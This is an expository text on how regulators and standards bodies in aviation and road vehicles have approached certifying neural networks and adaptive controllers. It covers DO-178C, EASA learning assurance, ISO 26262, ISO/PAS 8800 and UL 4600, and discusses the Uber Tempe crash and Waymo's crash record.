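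Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that the FAA had never certified an adaptive controller, one that learns, for civil airspace. Jacklin, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, went through 25 topics in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, and judged six of them harder to address for adaptive software. Most of the six concerned requirements, performance and tests. Engineers can state how much extra gain or delay a conventional controller will tolerate before it becomes unstable, but no comparably established measures existed for adaptive controllers.

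The learning itself also caused trouble. A high learning rate can make the controls oscillate, especially when the sensors are noisy. Once the aircraft is flying well, the error signal is mostly noise, and an algorithm that estimates the aircraft's characteristics may start fitting that noise. Engineers can keep the learning on track by adding small disturbances to the controls, which makes the flight somewhat less smooth, or they can switch learning off when the error is low. Jacklin wrote that such improvised remedies are hard to verify analytically.

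Some developers said existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin accepted that they could write the required documents, but DO-178B has no measure of whether an adaptive system's requirements and tests are good enough. The FAA and its designated engineers decide that case by case, and they had no approved adaptive system to compare a new one with. This part of the obstacle was institutional, and railway developers faced it too.

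Military engineers went further. Wilkinson and colleagues list a guided bomb that Boeing produced among the uses of adaptive control. Jacklin thought a military user in restricted airspace might tolerate occasional failures that would be unacceptable in civil aviation. Military use therefore shows that adaptive control can be useful, but not that it meets a civil standard.

### Three objectives that a changing controller struggles to meet

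*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a report for NASA by Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, traces the problem to civil certification's assumption that engineers will completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. A 2016 study for the FAA by Wilkinson and colleagues starts from the same premise and adds that engineers must be able to predict the behaviour.

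For the second half of that study, a team at Honeywell compared an example controller with the objectives of DO-178C. The controller learns during flight but applies what it has learned only after a trigger, such as a pilot command or a detected failure.

A much simpler controller is enough to show the main difficulties. Suppose that it moves the elevator by *k* times the error in the aircraft's pitch, and that it learns *k* in flight:

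```
elevator = k * pitch_error
```

DO-178C requires correct test procedures, including the expected result of each test. For a pitch error of 2 degrees, the expected elevator movement is 2 degrees if *k* is 1.0, but 2.8 degrees if *k* has risen to 1.4. Either may be right, depending on what has happened to the aircraft. Honeywell's team pointed out that the learned values may be unknown in service, so nobody can say what the output should be. A tester can still set *k* by hand and check one case, but ten learned parameters with only 20 settings each have about 10 trillion combinations at a single speed and altitude.

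Structural coverage is as uninformative here as it is for a frozen network, because a single test executes the line of code above, regardless of the value of *k*. Unlike a frozen network's weights, *k* can also change after the test. Honeywell's team wanted a measure of how much of the learned range engineers had checked, but knew of none.

Traceability is harder to judge, and the specialists disagreed. Jacklin did not think the design and traceability document would be more difficult to produce for adaptive software. Honeywell's team thought traceability would be difficult, because the trace must show that the software does everything intended and nothing else. Both can be right. An engineer can easily write a comment linking the learning rule to the requirement "compensate for a jammed tail surface", but that comment does not show that somebody intended every value of *k* the rule could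 produce.

Honeywell's team did not think these difficulties justified a ban. They proposed restricting each learned value to a range in which engineers had proved the aircraft stable, monitoring the controller in flight, and switching to another mode if it left that range. Engineers would rely more on mathematical proof and simulation, rather than on testing alone, and the regulations would need no major change. The NASA team had used a similar limiter and fallback on the F-15, but had not managed to prove stability. Honeywell's team acknowledged that some of the necessary analysis tools did not exist, and its table of objectives was incomplete.

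Most of these objections are technical by the test used here, because a developer could in principle answer them, for example with an expected result for each test or a proof of stability over a stated range. They also don't cover systems trained beforehand and then kept fixed, which Honeywell's team deliberately left out.

### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first plan for AI in February 2020. It also worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft, on what evidence a developer should provide for a neural network trained before delivery. Their first study, published in March 2020, used a system that guides an aircraft to a runway. The second, which ended in May 2021, used one that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and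 colleagues, 2024), a reissue of the second report, describes the resulting process.

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, going down one side from requirements to code and up the other through successive tests. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for data and training, which makes a W. EASA calls the added work learning assurance.

Suppose a developer wants a network to find light aircraft in camera images. As in conventional development, the developer first sets requirements, such as the distance at which the system must detect the aircraft and the weather in which it must work. The developer then collects and labels images according to those requirements and divides them into sets for training, for choosing between models, and for the final test. If the system must work in low sun and over snow-covered ground, the images must cover those conditions.

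Before training, the developer decides how to measure performance, which kinds of network to try and how to select the best. The developer then alternates between training models and checking them on the second set of images until choosing one, and uses the test set only after that. If the developer instead tried fifty models on the test images and kept the best, that model might just happen to suit those images, and its score would then be too high. Cima and colleagues correct a passage in the 2020 report that could have misled readers about this. They allow tests of several models on the same set only under careful control.

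The test results, including the kinds of image on which the network fails, go into the safety assessment. This completes the first V, but the trained model still has to run on an aircraft. Developers usually train the model on one kind of computer and run it on another in flight, and they may simplify it to make it fit, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. That could change an answer near the decision threshold, so they test the converted model for accuracy, running time and memory use. An independent check also covers whether the developer used the data correctly throughout and whether the data matched the requirements. Finally, engineers test the whole system in the conventional way.

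The measured performance is meaningful only if images in service resemble those used in development. Cima and colleagues therefore want the system to monitor its inputs for unfamiliar images. They also combine the network with conventional tracking software, which can use a series of images rather than just one.

Learning assurance links each requirement to the data and the data to a measured result but, like Aravantinos and Diehl's method, it does not explain why the weights meet the requirement. EASA has in effect accepted that a developer may not be able to explain this and has asked for different evidence. This is a considerable change for a regulator, though EASA made it with help from a company that wanted to sell such systems. The DEEL working group, which wrote the 2021 white paper on machine learning in certified systems, separately reached compatible findings.

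### From guidance to draft rules

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, formed a joint committee on AI that included manufacturers, regulators and universities. The committee first described the problems with existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a 61-page "statement of concerns". The document's main concerns were the loss of traceability and a detailed design that people cannot readily understand.

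The aviation committee had much the same concerns that the railway drafters would list in 2026. It set out to write accepted methods itself, whereas the railway drafters left their "not recommended" mark in place until someone else produced them.

The FAA's roadmap leaves online learning to research. American work on certification continues. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

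The EU's AI Act requires aviation rules to take account of its provisions on high-risk AI, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07, its proposal of November 2025, as a response to those provisions. The proposal contains detailed specifications for assurance, human factors and ethics. It is a general framework, which EASA plans to apply to particular areas of aviation in a second proposal.

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people:

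| Level | What the AI does | In the November 2025 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports a person's perception, analysis or decisions | Yes |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically, under a person's oversight | Yes |
| 3 | Operates with little or no intervention by a person in real time | No |

These levels are easy to confuse with design assurance levels (DALs). EASA's levels describe how work is divided between the human and the machine, while a DAL reflects the harm that a failure could cause. A system that only advises a pilot is at Level 1 even if bad advice could be dangerous.

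The proposal covers supervised learning, in which developers provide the right answer for each example, and unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns without such answers. EASA will later extend the framework to other kinds of AI, including generative systems, according to the announcement reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems.

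In June 2026 EASA (2026) went further in a draft concept paper, which is guidance, not a rule. It covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also considers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA took comments on the paper until 12 August. EASA is therefore studying advanced automation well before it is ready to write rules for it.

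The November proposal was still unfinished in September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to them, and the second proposal was still to come. That month the agency held a competition for AI systems and chose ten finalists from 50 entries. One was a cockpit system that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainties, though its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, stressed that the pilot still makes the decisions. Another finalist analyses safety reports, and a third helps engineers with certification paperwork.

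In September, EASA (2026) also briefed aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific on its approach. It wrote that engineers may not be able to describe a trained system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, and asked for evidence in proportion to the risk. EASA does not treat human supervision as a complete answer, because people may trust a system too much or too little. It wants developers to qualify AI tools used in engineering and other aviation work if people rely on the output without checking it. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This is close to the railway committee's view of AI tools that write code.

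### What draft ARP6983/ED-324 would allow

The joint committee's standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, is meant to give developers the detailed steps for certifying a learned component. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides presented to the FAA in August 2025, describes a draft.

The first edition applies only to supervised learning that finishes before use, so it would exclude a controller like the F-15's. It also covers nothing above DAL C, or the equivalent grades for air traffic systems. DAL C is for functions whose failure would be "major", for instance by noticeably increasing the crew's workload, but not hazardous or catastrophic. The first edition also leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee has set up separate groups to study.

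Under the draft, developers assess one or more models, together with the data processing the models need to run, as a single "machine learning constituent". In the aircraft detector, this would include the network and probably the code that prepares each camera image for it. Existing standards continue to apply to the conventional software outside the constituent and to the design of the whole system.

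The authors regard a deployed model as software, which is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This differs from Braband and Schäbe's railway proposal to treat a network's mistakes as random failures. The authors also say that safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error, so a "correct" model is presumably one that makes no more mistakes than its requirements allow. That reading would let a yes-or-no verdict apply to a component whose outputs are always approximate.

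EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. This poorly describes the frozen networks in the draft, which are ordinarily deterministic. The phrase comes from a statement of the group's aims, not from the standard, but it shows that this misconception can persist even among specialists. The group's secretary is Zakrzewski, who had argued against the misconception in a fuel-gauge patent.

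The standard has taken longer than planned. An earlier version of EUROCAE's page gave a target of 31 December 2025. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and by August the target was June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) included ED-324 among the standards still under development. At the start of December 2026, EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting papers on use cases and reinforcement learning were due in mid-2027.

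As with the FAA's circular on system safety, the delays don't necessarily mean resistance. Regulators and manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic have to agree on a new subject, and many of the comments may have come from people who wanted a better standard.

### Why the draft stops at DAL C

The committee set the ceiling mainly because machine learning is new to certified aircraft. According to its slides, the limit "guards against novelty uncertainties" and so avoids risk in the finished product. The slides describe this approach as incremental and cautious. For similar reasons, the committee restricts the first edition to models trained by supervised learning before use, which rules out online learning and limits how developers can build a model into a system.

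There is a good case for starting this way. If learning assurance misses some kind of fault, engineers will probably find it in service, and it is much better to find it in a function that cannot cause a crash. The FAA and EASA would also get the precedents that Jacklin found missing in 2008.

However, novelty is a less precise objection than those Honeywell's team raised against adaptive controllers. A developer can answer a request for a stability proof by producing one, but cannot show that a technique is no longer new. The slides do not name a result or an amount of experience that would justify raising the ceiling. The planned second edition will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, but the slides do not say that it will go above DAL C. The ceiling could therefore remain after the uncertainty behind it has been resolved, unless the committee decides what would justify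 lifting it.

The ceiling also applies no matter how well engineers can check a network. A developer with a complete proof for one of the small networks that Cofer wanted regulators to accept at DAL A could not use the draft standard even at DAL B, while another developer could use it at DAL C for an image network that nobody can fully verify. Even if testing cannot justify a level above DAL C, a proof does not depend on testing.

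A developer who wants to use a network in a function above the ceiling has two options. The first is to pair the network with conventional equipment. A component's DAL depends partly on whether other, independent components would also have to fail before an accident, so this pairing may keep the network at DAL C. NASA used a related arrangement on the F-15, where higher-grade computers limited the network's commands. The second option is to negotiate special terms with the regulator for a single project, but the developer would have no agreed method or earlier approval to cite.

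## Cars: deployment first, standards afterwards

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they can put a learned component on the road without prior approval or an agreed method for showing that it is safe. Some companies have used this freedom to run driverless cars that use neural networks to detect pedestrians and other traffic. They hold that a developer should make a safety case, deploy the car in limited conditions, and then use its road record as evidence. Most of the standards that explain how to argue that such a car is safe came after the first driverless cars were already on the road.

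### Steering and misfires

In the late 1980s Pomerleau, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a van. It received a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and output a steering direction. A few minutes of human driving provided enough training examples. Because good drivers rarely wander out of their lane, these examples did not show how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau created recovery examples by shifting the images sideways and calculating how a driver would have steered back. ALVINN drove on public roads in the early 1990s with a person ready to take over, but it remained a research project.

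Ford chose a less ambitious task, detecting engine misfires. A misfire occurs when the fuel in a cylinder fails to burn properly, which raises emissions and can melt the catalytic converter. New US legislation required cars sold from the mid-1990s to diagnose such faults while driving. Marko's *Neural Network Application to Diagnostics and Control of Vehicle Control Systems* describes an early Ford test that included potholed roads, hard acceleration and hard braking. The network correctly classified 7,419 of 7,432 normal firings and 150 of 154 misfires. Some of the 13 false alarms may have been real misfires that Ford had not induced, but it had no independent detector to check them. Marko expected that only networks trained beforehand could go into cars at first, because a network that kept learning would need more computing power and probably someone to supply the right answers.

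Thirteen false alarms in 7,432 engine firings was still far too many. An engine fires more than a billion times in a car's life, so that rate would produce about 1.75 million false alarms. JPL, the NASA laboratory that designed a neural-network chip for the job, said the error rate had to be below one in a million (JPL 1998). Ford licensed the chip in 1998.

The network did reach production. *Aston Martin DB9 is High-Tech Under the Hood* (Thomas 2004), a text from Ford's communications staff, describes a misfire network in the 2005 DB9 that ran on a separate chip costing about $5. The car's twelve cylinders fire so often that conventional computing could not meet the legal requirements. Ford's engineers drove a car in every condition they could think of and forced it to misfire. They tested the network on about 30 per cent of the data, which they had held back, and then on data from a different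 car. In service, once the network had detected a set number of misfires, the system turned on the Check Engine light and shut down the faulty cylinder, so the network's role was more than advisory.

Ford stated that the system met all misfire regulations worldwide. These emissions rules require a car to detect misfires but let the manufacturer choose the method. The California Air Resources Board approves diagnostic systems based on documents and demonstration tests. Nobody had to trace the network's weights to requirements, and ISO 26262 did not yet exist. There is no published account of a separate safety review of the network. The stakes were also low, since a false alarm would send the owner to the garage and perhaps disable one of the twelve cylinders.

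In *Neural Networks in Automotive Applications* (2008), Prokhorov confirmed that a misfire network was in production but wrote that most such technology was still at the research stage. Prokhorov, who worked for Toyota, gave the black-box nature of networks as one reason, but thought business conservatism and the cost of replacing existing systems were perhaps more compelling. Prokhorov recommended verifying networks with the kind of random testing that Zakrzewski had proposed for the fuel gauge. About 14 million trials without a failure would support an error rate below one in a million, and at a millisecond each they would take less than four hours. A network at exactly that limit would still make a thousand mistakes in a billion firings, so it helped that Ford's system waited for several misfires before acting.

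### Where ISO 26262 did not fit

ISO 26262 first appeared in 2011. Its software section listed techniques and how strongly it recommended each one at each automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Unlike the railway standard, it had no row advising against AI, but many of its techniques made sense only for code that a person had written.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, went through all 75 software techniques. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only for individual units, such as a pedestrian recogniser, and would connect the units with ordinary code. Of the 34 techniques for units, about 40 per cent, or roughly 14, did not apply to a learned component at all. The other 20 or so applied either directly or after some adaptation:

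| Technique | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at boundary values | Applies | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
| Fault injection | Applies | Engineers can break links or change weights at random |
| Walk-through of the design | Needs adapting | Reviewers cannot follow a network as they follow code |
| No multiple use of variable names | Does not apply | A trained model has nothing that corresponds to it |

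The count partly overstates the problem, because it includes rules, such as the use of clear variable names, whose absence from a network makes nobody less safe. Salay and colleagues therefore suggested that the standard should require techniques by their purpose, such as making a design easier to understand, rather than by their details. They also pointed out that the existing list made it hard to accept some mature styles of conventional programming, so its exclusion of networks looks more like inertia in the standard than a judgement about machine learning.

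Their other, more serious finding was that ISO 26262, like civil aviation certification, assumes that engineers can specify a component completely and verify it. A set of training images is never complete. For some tasks a complete specification may not be possible, because people recognise a pedestrian partly from examples and not from a list of rules. Salay and colleagues proposed requiring only partial specifications for such tasks. For instance, specifying that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall would allow a simple check to remove some false detections.

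They did not want the standard to encourage end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into steering commands as ALVINN had done. Engineers cannot divide such a network into stable parts to assess separately, and retraining it on slightly different data may completely rearrange its internal structure.

The second edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles but did not solve these problems. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) went through the standard's software section requirement by requirement and proposed changes and additions for networks trained on labelled examples. It also described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "still in its infancy".

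### What the later documents added

A car can cause harm even when every part works as designed. Low sun may blind a working camera, or a network may fail to recognise someone in an unusual costume. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it does not cover these cases. ISO 21448 covers them under the name "safety of the intended functionality", along with misuse that a manufacturer could foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road. It appeared as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

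Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the design. They classify driving situations as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They reduce the known hazards through analysis and design changes, and use road tests and simulation to find new ones. They can never show that they have found every hazard, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

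UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to make a safety case, which is an argument that the vehicle is safe. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked on vehicle software for many years, led the drafting. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes that the argument must consider and calls for an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a design method or set an acceptable crash rate. Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicle is in service. If the safety case assumes that cars rarely enter roadworks by mistake, for example, the developer has to count how often they do.

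*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) found broad agreement in the German car industry that structured safety arguments were a suitable way to assure such systems.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers machine-learned components in cars. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a network that estimates a battery's charge, shows that ISO 26262 covers the electronics and conventional software, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models. ISO 21448 also applies to functions that use complex sensors, such as cameras.

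### A pedestrian detector, argued step by step

Suppose a driverless taxi travels at up to 50 km/h in a city, and a network must find pedestrians in its camera images. The figures for the taxi are invented.

The engineers start by assessing the risk at the level of the vehicle. The function that brakes for pedestrians gets ASIL D, the strictest level, because a failure could kill someone, the situation is common in a city, and no driver is there to intervene. The engineers then need a requirement for the network. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists the sources that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for setting one, including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses that engineers discover in operation.

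At 50 km/h the taxi covers 13.9 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs:

```
13.9*0.5 + 13.9²/(2*7) ≈ 21 metres to stop
```

The engineers decide that the network must be able to detect a pedestrian from 30 metres away. That is nine metres beyond the taxi's stopping distance. The taxi covers those nine metres in about 0.65 seconds, which is enough time for six pictures at ten per second. The taxi can stop in time if the network finds the pedestrian in any of them.

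The network's misses across six pictures of a pedestrian are not independent, because the pictures show the same person in the same coat and light. If they were independent, a network that misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of pictures would miss all six about once in 64 million encounters. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 looks so unfamiliar that the network never recognises them, it will fail at least once in 10,000 encounters, however good its average score. The requirement therefore has to limit the number of pedestrians missed, rather than the number of pictures in which the network misses someone.

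The data must cover the people and conditions the taxi will meet, including children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles, by day and night and in rain. The engineers record how well the network detects each group. If it detects all of 3,000 randomly chosen pedestrians, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. To make the same claim about wheelchair users at night, they would need it to detect all of 3,000 randomly chosen wheelchair users at night.

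The result is a chain of claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is right | Stopping distances, hazard analysis | Has anyone overlooked a hazard? |
| The data are adequate | Counts for each group and condition, checks on labels | Who is missing from the images? |
| The network meets the requirement | Tests on separate data | Do the tests resemble the streets? |
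| The car tolerates some misses | A second sensor, tests of the whole car | Do both sensors fail together? |
| The argument stays true in service | Records of near misses, checks on unfamiliar inputs | Will engineers notice a miss? |

Much of the taxi's safety depends on the second sensor. Suppose the taxi has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 hours. A network that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would then cause a dangerous failure about once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a radar also misses one in 1,000, and its misses are independent of the camera's, the combined rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. This matches the ASIL D limit for random hardware faults, but no rule makes that limit the right target for a network's mistakes.

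*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. An engineer can therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 and still have no agreed limit on how often the AI component may miss a pedestrian.

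The standards fit newer kinds of AI less well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. In one of its examples, a model answers too slowly and delays the steering.

### The death in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was supposed to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, published its findings in 2019.

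The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, about a second before the impact, it delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had added to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. They had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever their system was driving.

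A better network might have labelled the pedestrian consistently. But the conventional software was designed to discard her positions and delay the brakes, and engineers could have found both choices in an ordinary review. Because the software did what its designers intended, the crash is a clear example of the hazards ISO 21448 covers.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at a phone. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager responsible for assessing risks, and it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The Information later reported that Miller, a manager who had worked on Uber's self-driving trucks, had warned executives about unsafe practices days before the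 crash. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight.

Uber later introduced a safety management system and published a framework for safety cases, but it sold the division in 2020. In 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) states that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. A poor record on the road can therefore end a programme, but only after someone has been hurt.

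### Tesla and the attentive driver

Tesla sells the public a driver-assistance system, Autopilot, that can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's safety argument therefore depends on the driver to catch the neural network's mistakes.

NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had played a part. It found that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. NHTSA then opened another investigation, this one into whether the recall had worked.

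Later investigations concerned the driving itself. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes that happened while Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system, was in use in sun glare, fog or dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A year later the agency opened an investigation into reports that the system had run red lights and entered the wrong lane.

Tesla replies that its systems need active supervision and that cars using Autopilot go much farther between crashes than the national average. That comparison is weak, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. Relying on supervision is also a problem, because monotonous supervision tires people's attention and many drivers trust such systems too much, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety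 (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. As the network becomes more reliable, drivers become less likely to be watching when it fails.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

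Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes, compared with 1,023 at the human rate. Waymo's count includes crashes whether or not its cars were at fault.

Waymo's figure comes from reports that NHTSA requires. For the figure for human drivers, its researchers take crashes from police records, exclude freeways, and divide by the miles that passenger vehicles drove. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, and raise the number of injury crashes because about 32 per cent of such crashes are not reported to the police.

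Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74 per cent. The correction improves Waymo's result, but most of the reduction does not depend on it. Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, a figure that uses no such correction. For serious injuries and deaths the reduction is 95 per cent, or about three crashes instead of 58.

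Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169.

Waymo produced these figures itself, so an outside study by the IIHS is valuable. Teoh and colleagues at the institute read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 per cent of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers, and their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers, and other drivers ran into them 40 per cent less often.

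In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35 per cent, and in Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, though the Austin sample was small. The researchers also had to guess what a human driver would have reported, and they call the method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage in enough detail and no national rule requires them to.

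Critics dispute how far the comparison extends. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the IIHS study left out freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes occur, and that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Empty trips could lower the injury rate without making the driving any safer. They cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and those do not depend on who is in the car. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

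### California closes the freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Several cars had driven into construction zones, and one had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Fortune reports that Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

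Waymo then paused its freeway service across the United States, for the second time that year. Before the pause, its cars had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its taxis continued to run on city streets.

The ban is consistent with the 82 per cent figure, because the human benchmark excludes freeways. But it exposes a weakness in relying on crash statistics, which leave out a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone, even though it might have killed a road worker. The DMV acted on the incidents before any of them caused an injury. Under UL 4600, developers should watch for such warnings themselves.

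### Objections from safety engineers

Koopman supports safety cases but has often criticised how companies use them. He wants independent assessment because people can miss mistakes in safety cases they wrote themselves. He has also urged developers to commit publicly to following the industry's own standards, including ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, which are all voluntary in the United States.

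Koopman also argues that a better average safety record is not enough. A fleet could have fewer crashes than human drivers and still shift some harm onto pedestrians, or repeatedly do something for which a court would call a human driver negligent. Since every car in the fleet runs the same software, one blind spot affects all of them. He also holds that even Waymo has not driven enough miles to support a firm conclusion about deaths.

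Waymo responds that it does not rely on the average alone. It calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, before they carry passengers. In a 2020 account of its methods, the company said it had adapted ideas from ISO 26262 to driverless cars instead of following the standard strictly. This is reasonable given what Salay and colleagues found, but it leaves outsiders with no fixed list to check the company's work against. Waymo has published more mileage and crash data than its competitors, which is why the IIHS could test its claims.

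Supporters of early deployment also argue that delaying self-driving cars will lead to more deaths, since nearly 40,000 people die on American roads each year. This argument holds only if the car is already safer than the drivers it replaces. Waymo's record now supports it for city streets. Uber could have made the same argument in 2018 without such a record, and that year its test car killed someone who might have survived under a more careful programme.

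Koopman's demands are technical by the test used here, because a developer could meet them with an independent assessment and published evidence. Most of these demands would also apply to a self-driving car without neural networks.

### The rules at the end of 2026

American carmakers still certify their own vehicles, but NHTSA can investigate defects and demand recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. In June 2025 it raised the damage threshold for reporting minor crashes, which made the reports more like human drivers' reports to the police. IIHS still considers the reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

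States control where driverless cars may operate. California issues separate permits for testing and for commercial service. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the state has banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways under both its driverless-testing and deployment permits. The ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems that led to it, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

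European authorities examine a vehicle type before it goes on sale. A 2022 EU regulation requires the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle to show the approval authority how it manages safety during development and in service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. This is more demanding than Waymo's benchmark, which includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

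## The argument that culture and standards inertia did most of the work

Safety engineers stated most of their objections in technical terms, as something a learned component lacks, but this does not establish why they objected. Engineers who distrust a technique out of habit will still give technical reasons, and a committee that has never reconsidered a rule can usually find a reason for it afterwards. Sociologists who study engineering have also argued that the evidence for conventional systems depends on shared judgement and long experience more than its formal appearance suggests. If so, engineers may be requiring a kind of evidence for neural networks that they never had for conventional systems.

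### What counts as a proof

MacKenzie (2004) concludes in *Mechanizing Proof* that people still rely on collective judgement when they use computers to prove programs correct, even though such proof looks like the most objective standard of evidence in engineering. The book draws on technical papers and extensive interviews to follow half a century of this work, and it identifies two ideals of proof. Mathematicians traditionally prove a theorem with an argument that convinces other mathematicians, while a formal, mechanised proof is a chain of steps so small that a computer can check each one. Even with a mechanised proof, somebody has to decide, for instance, that the specification describes the right behaviour and that the proof-checking program is sound.

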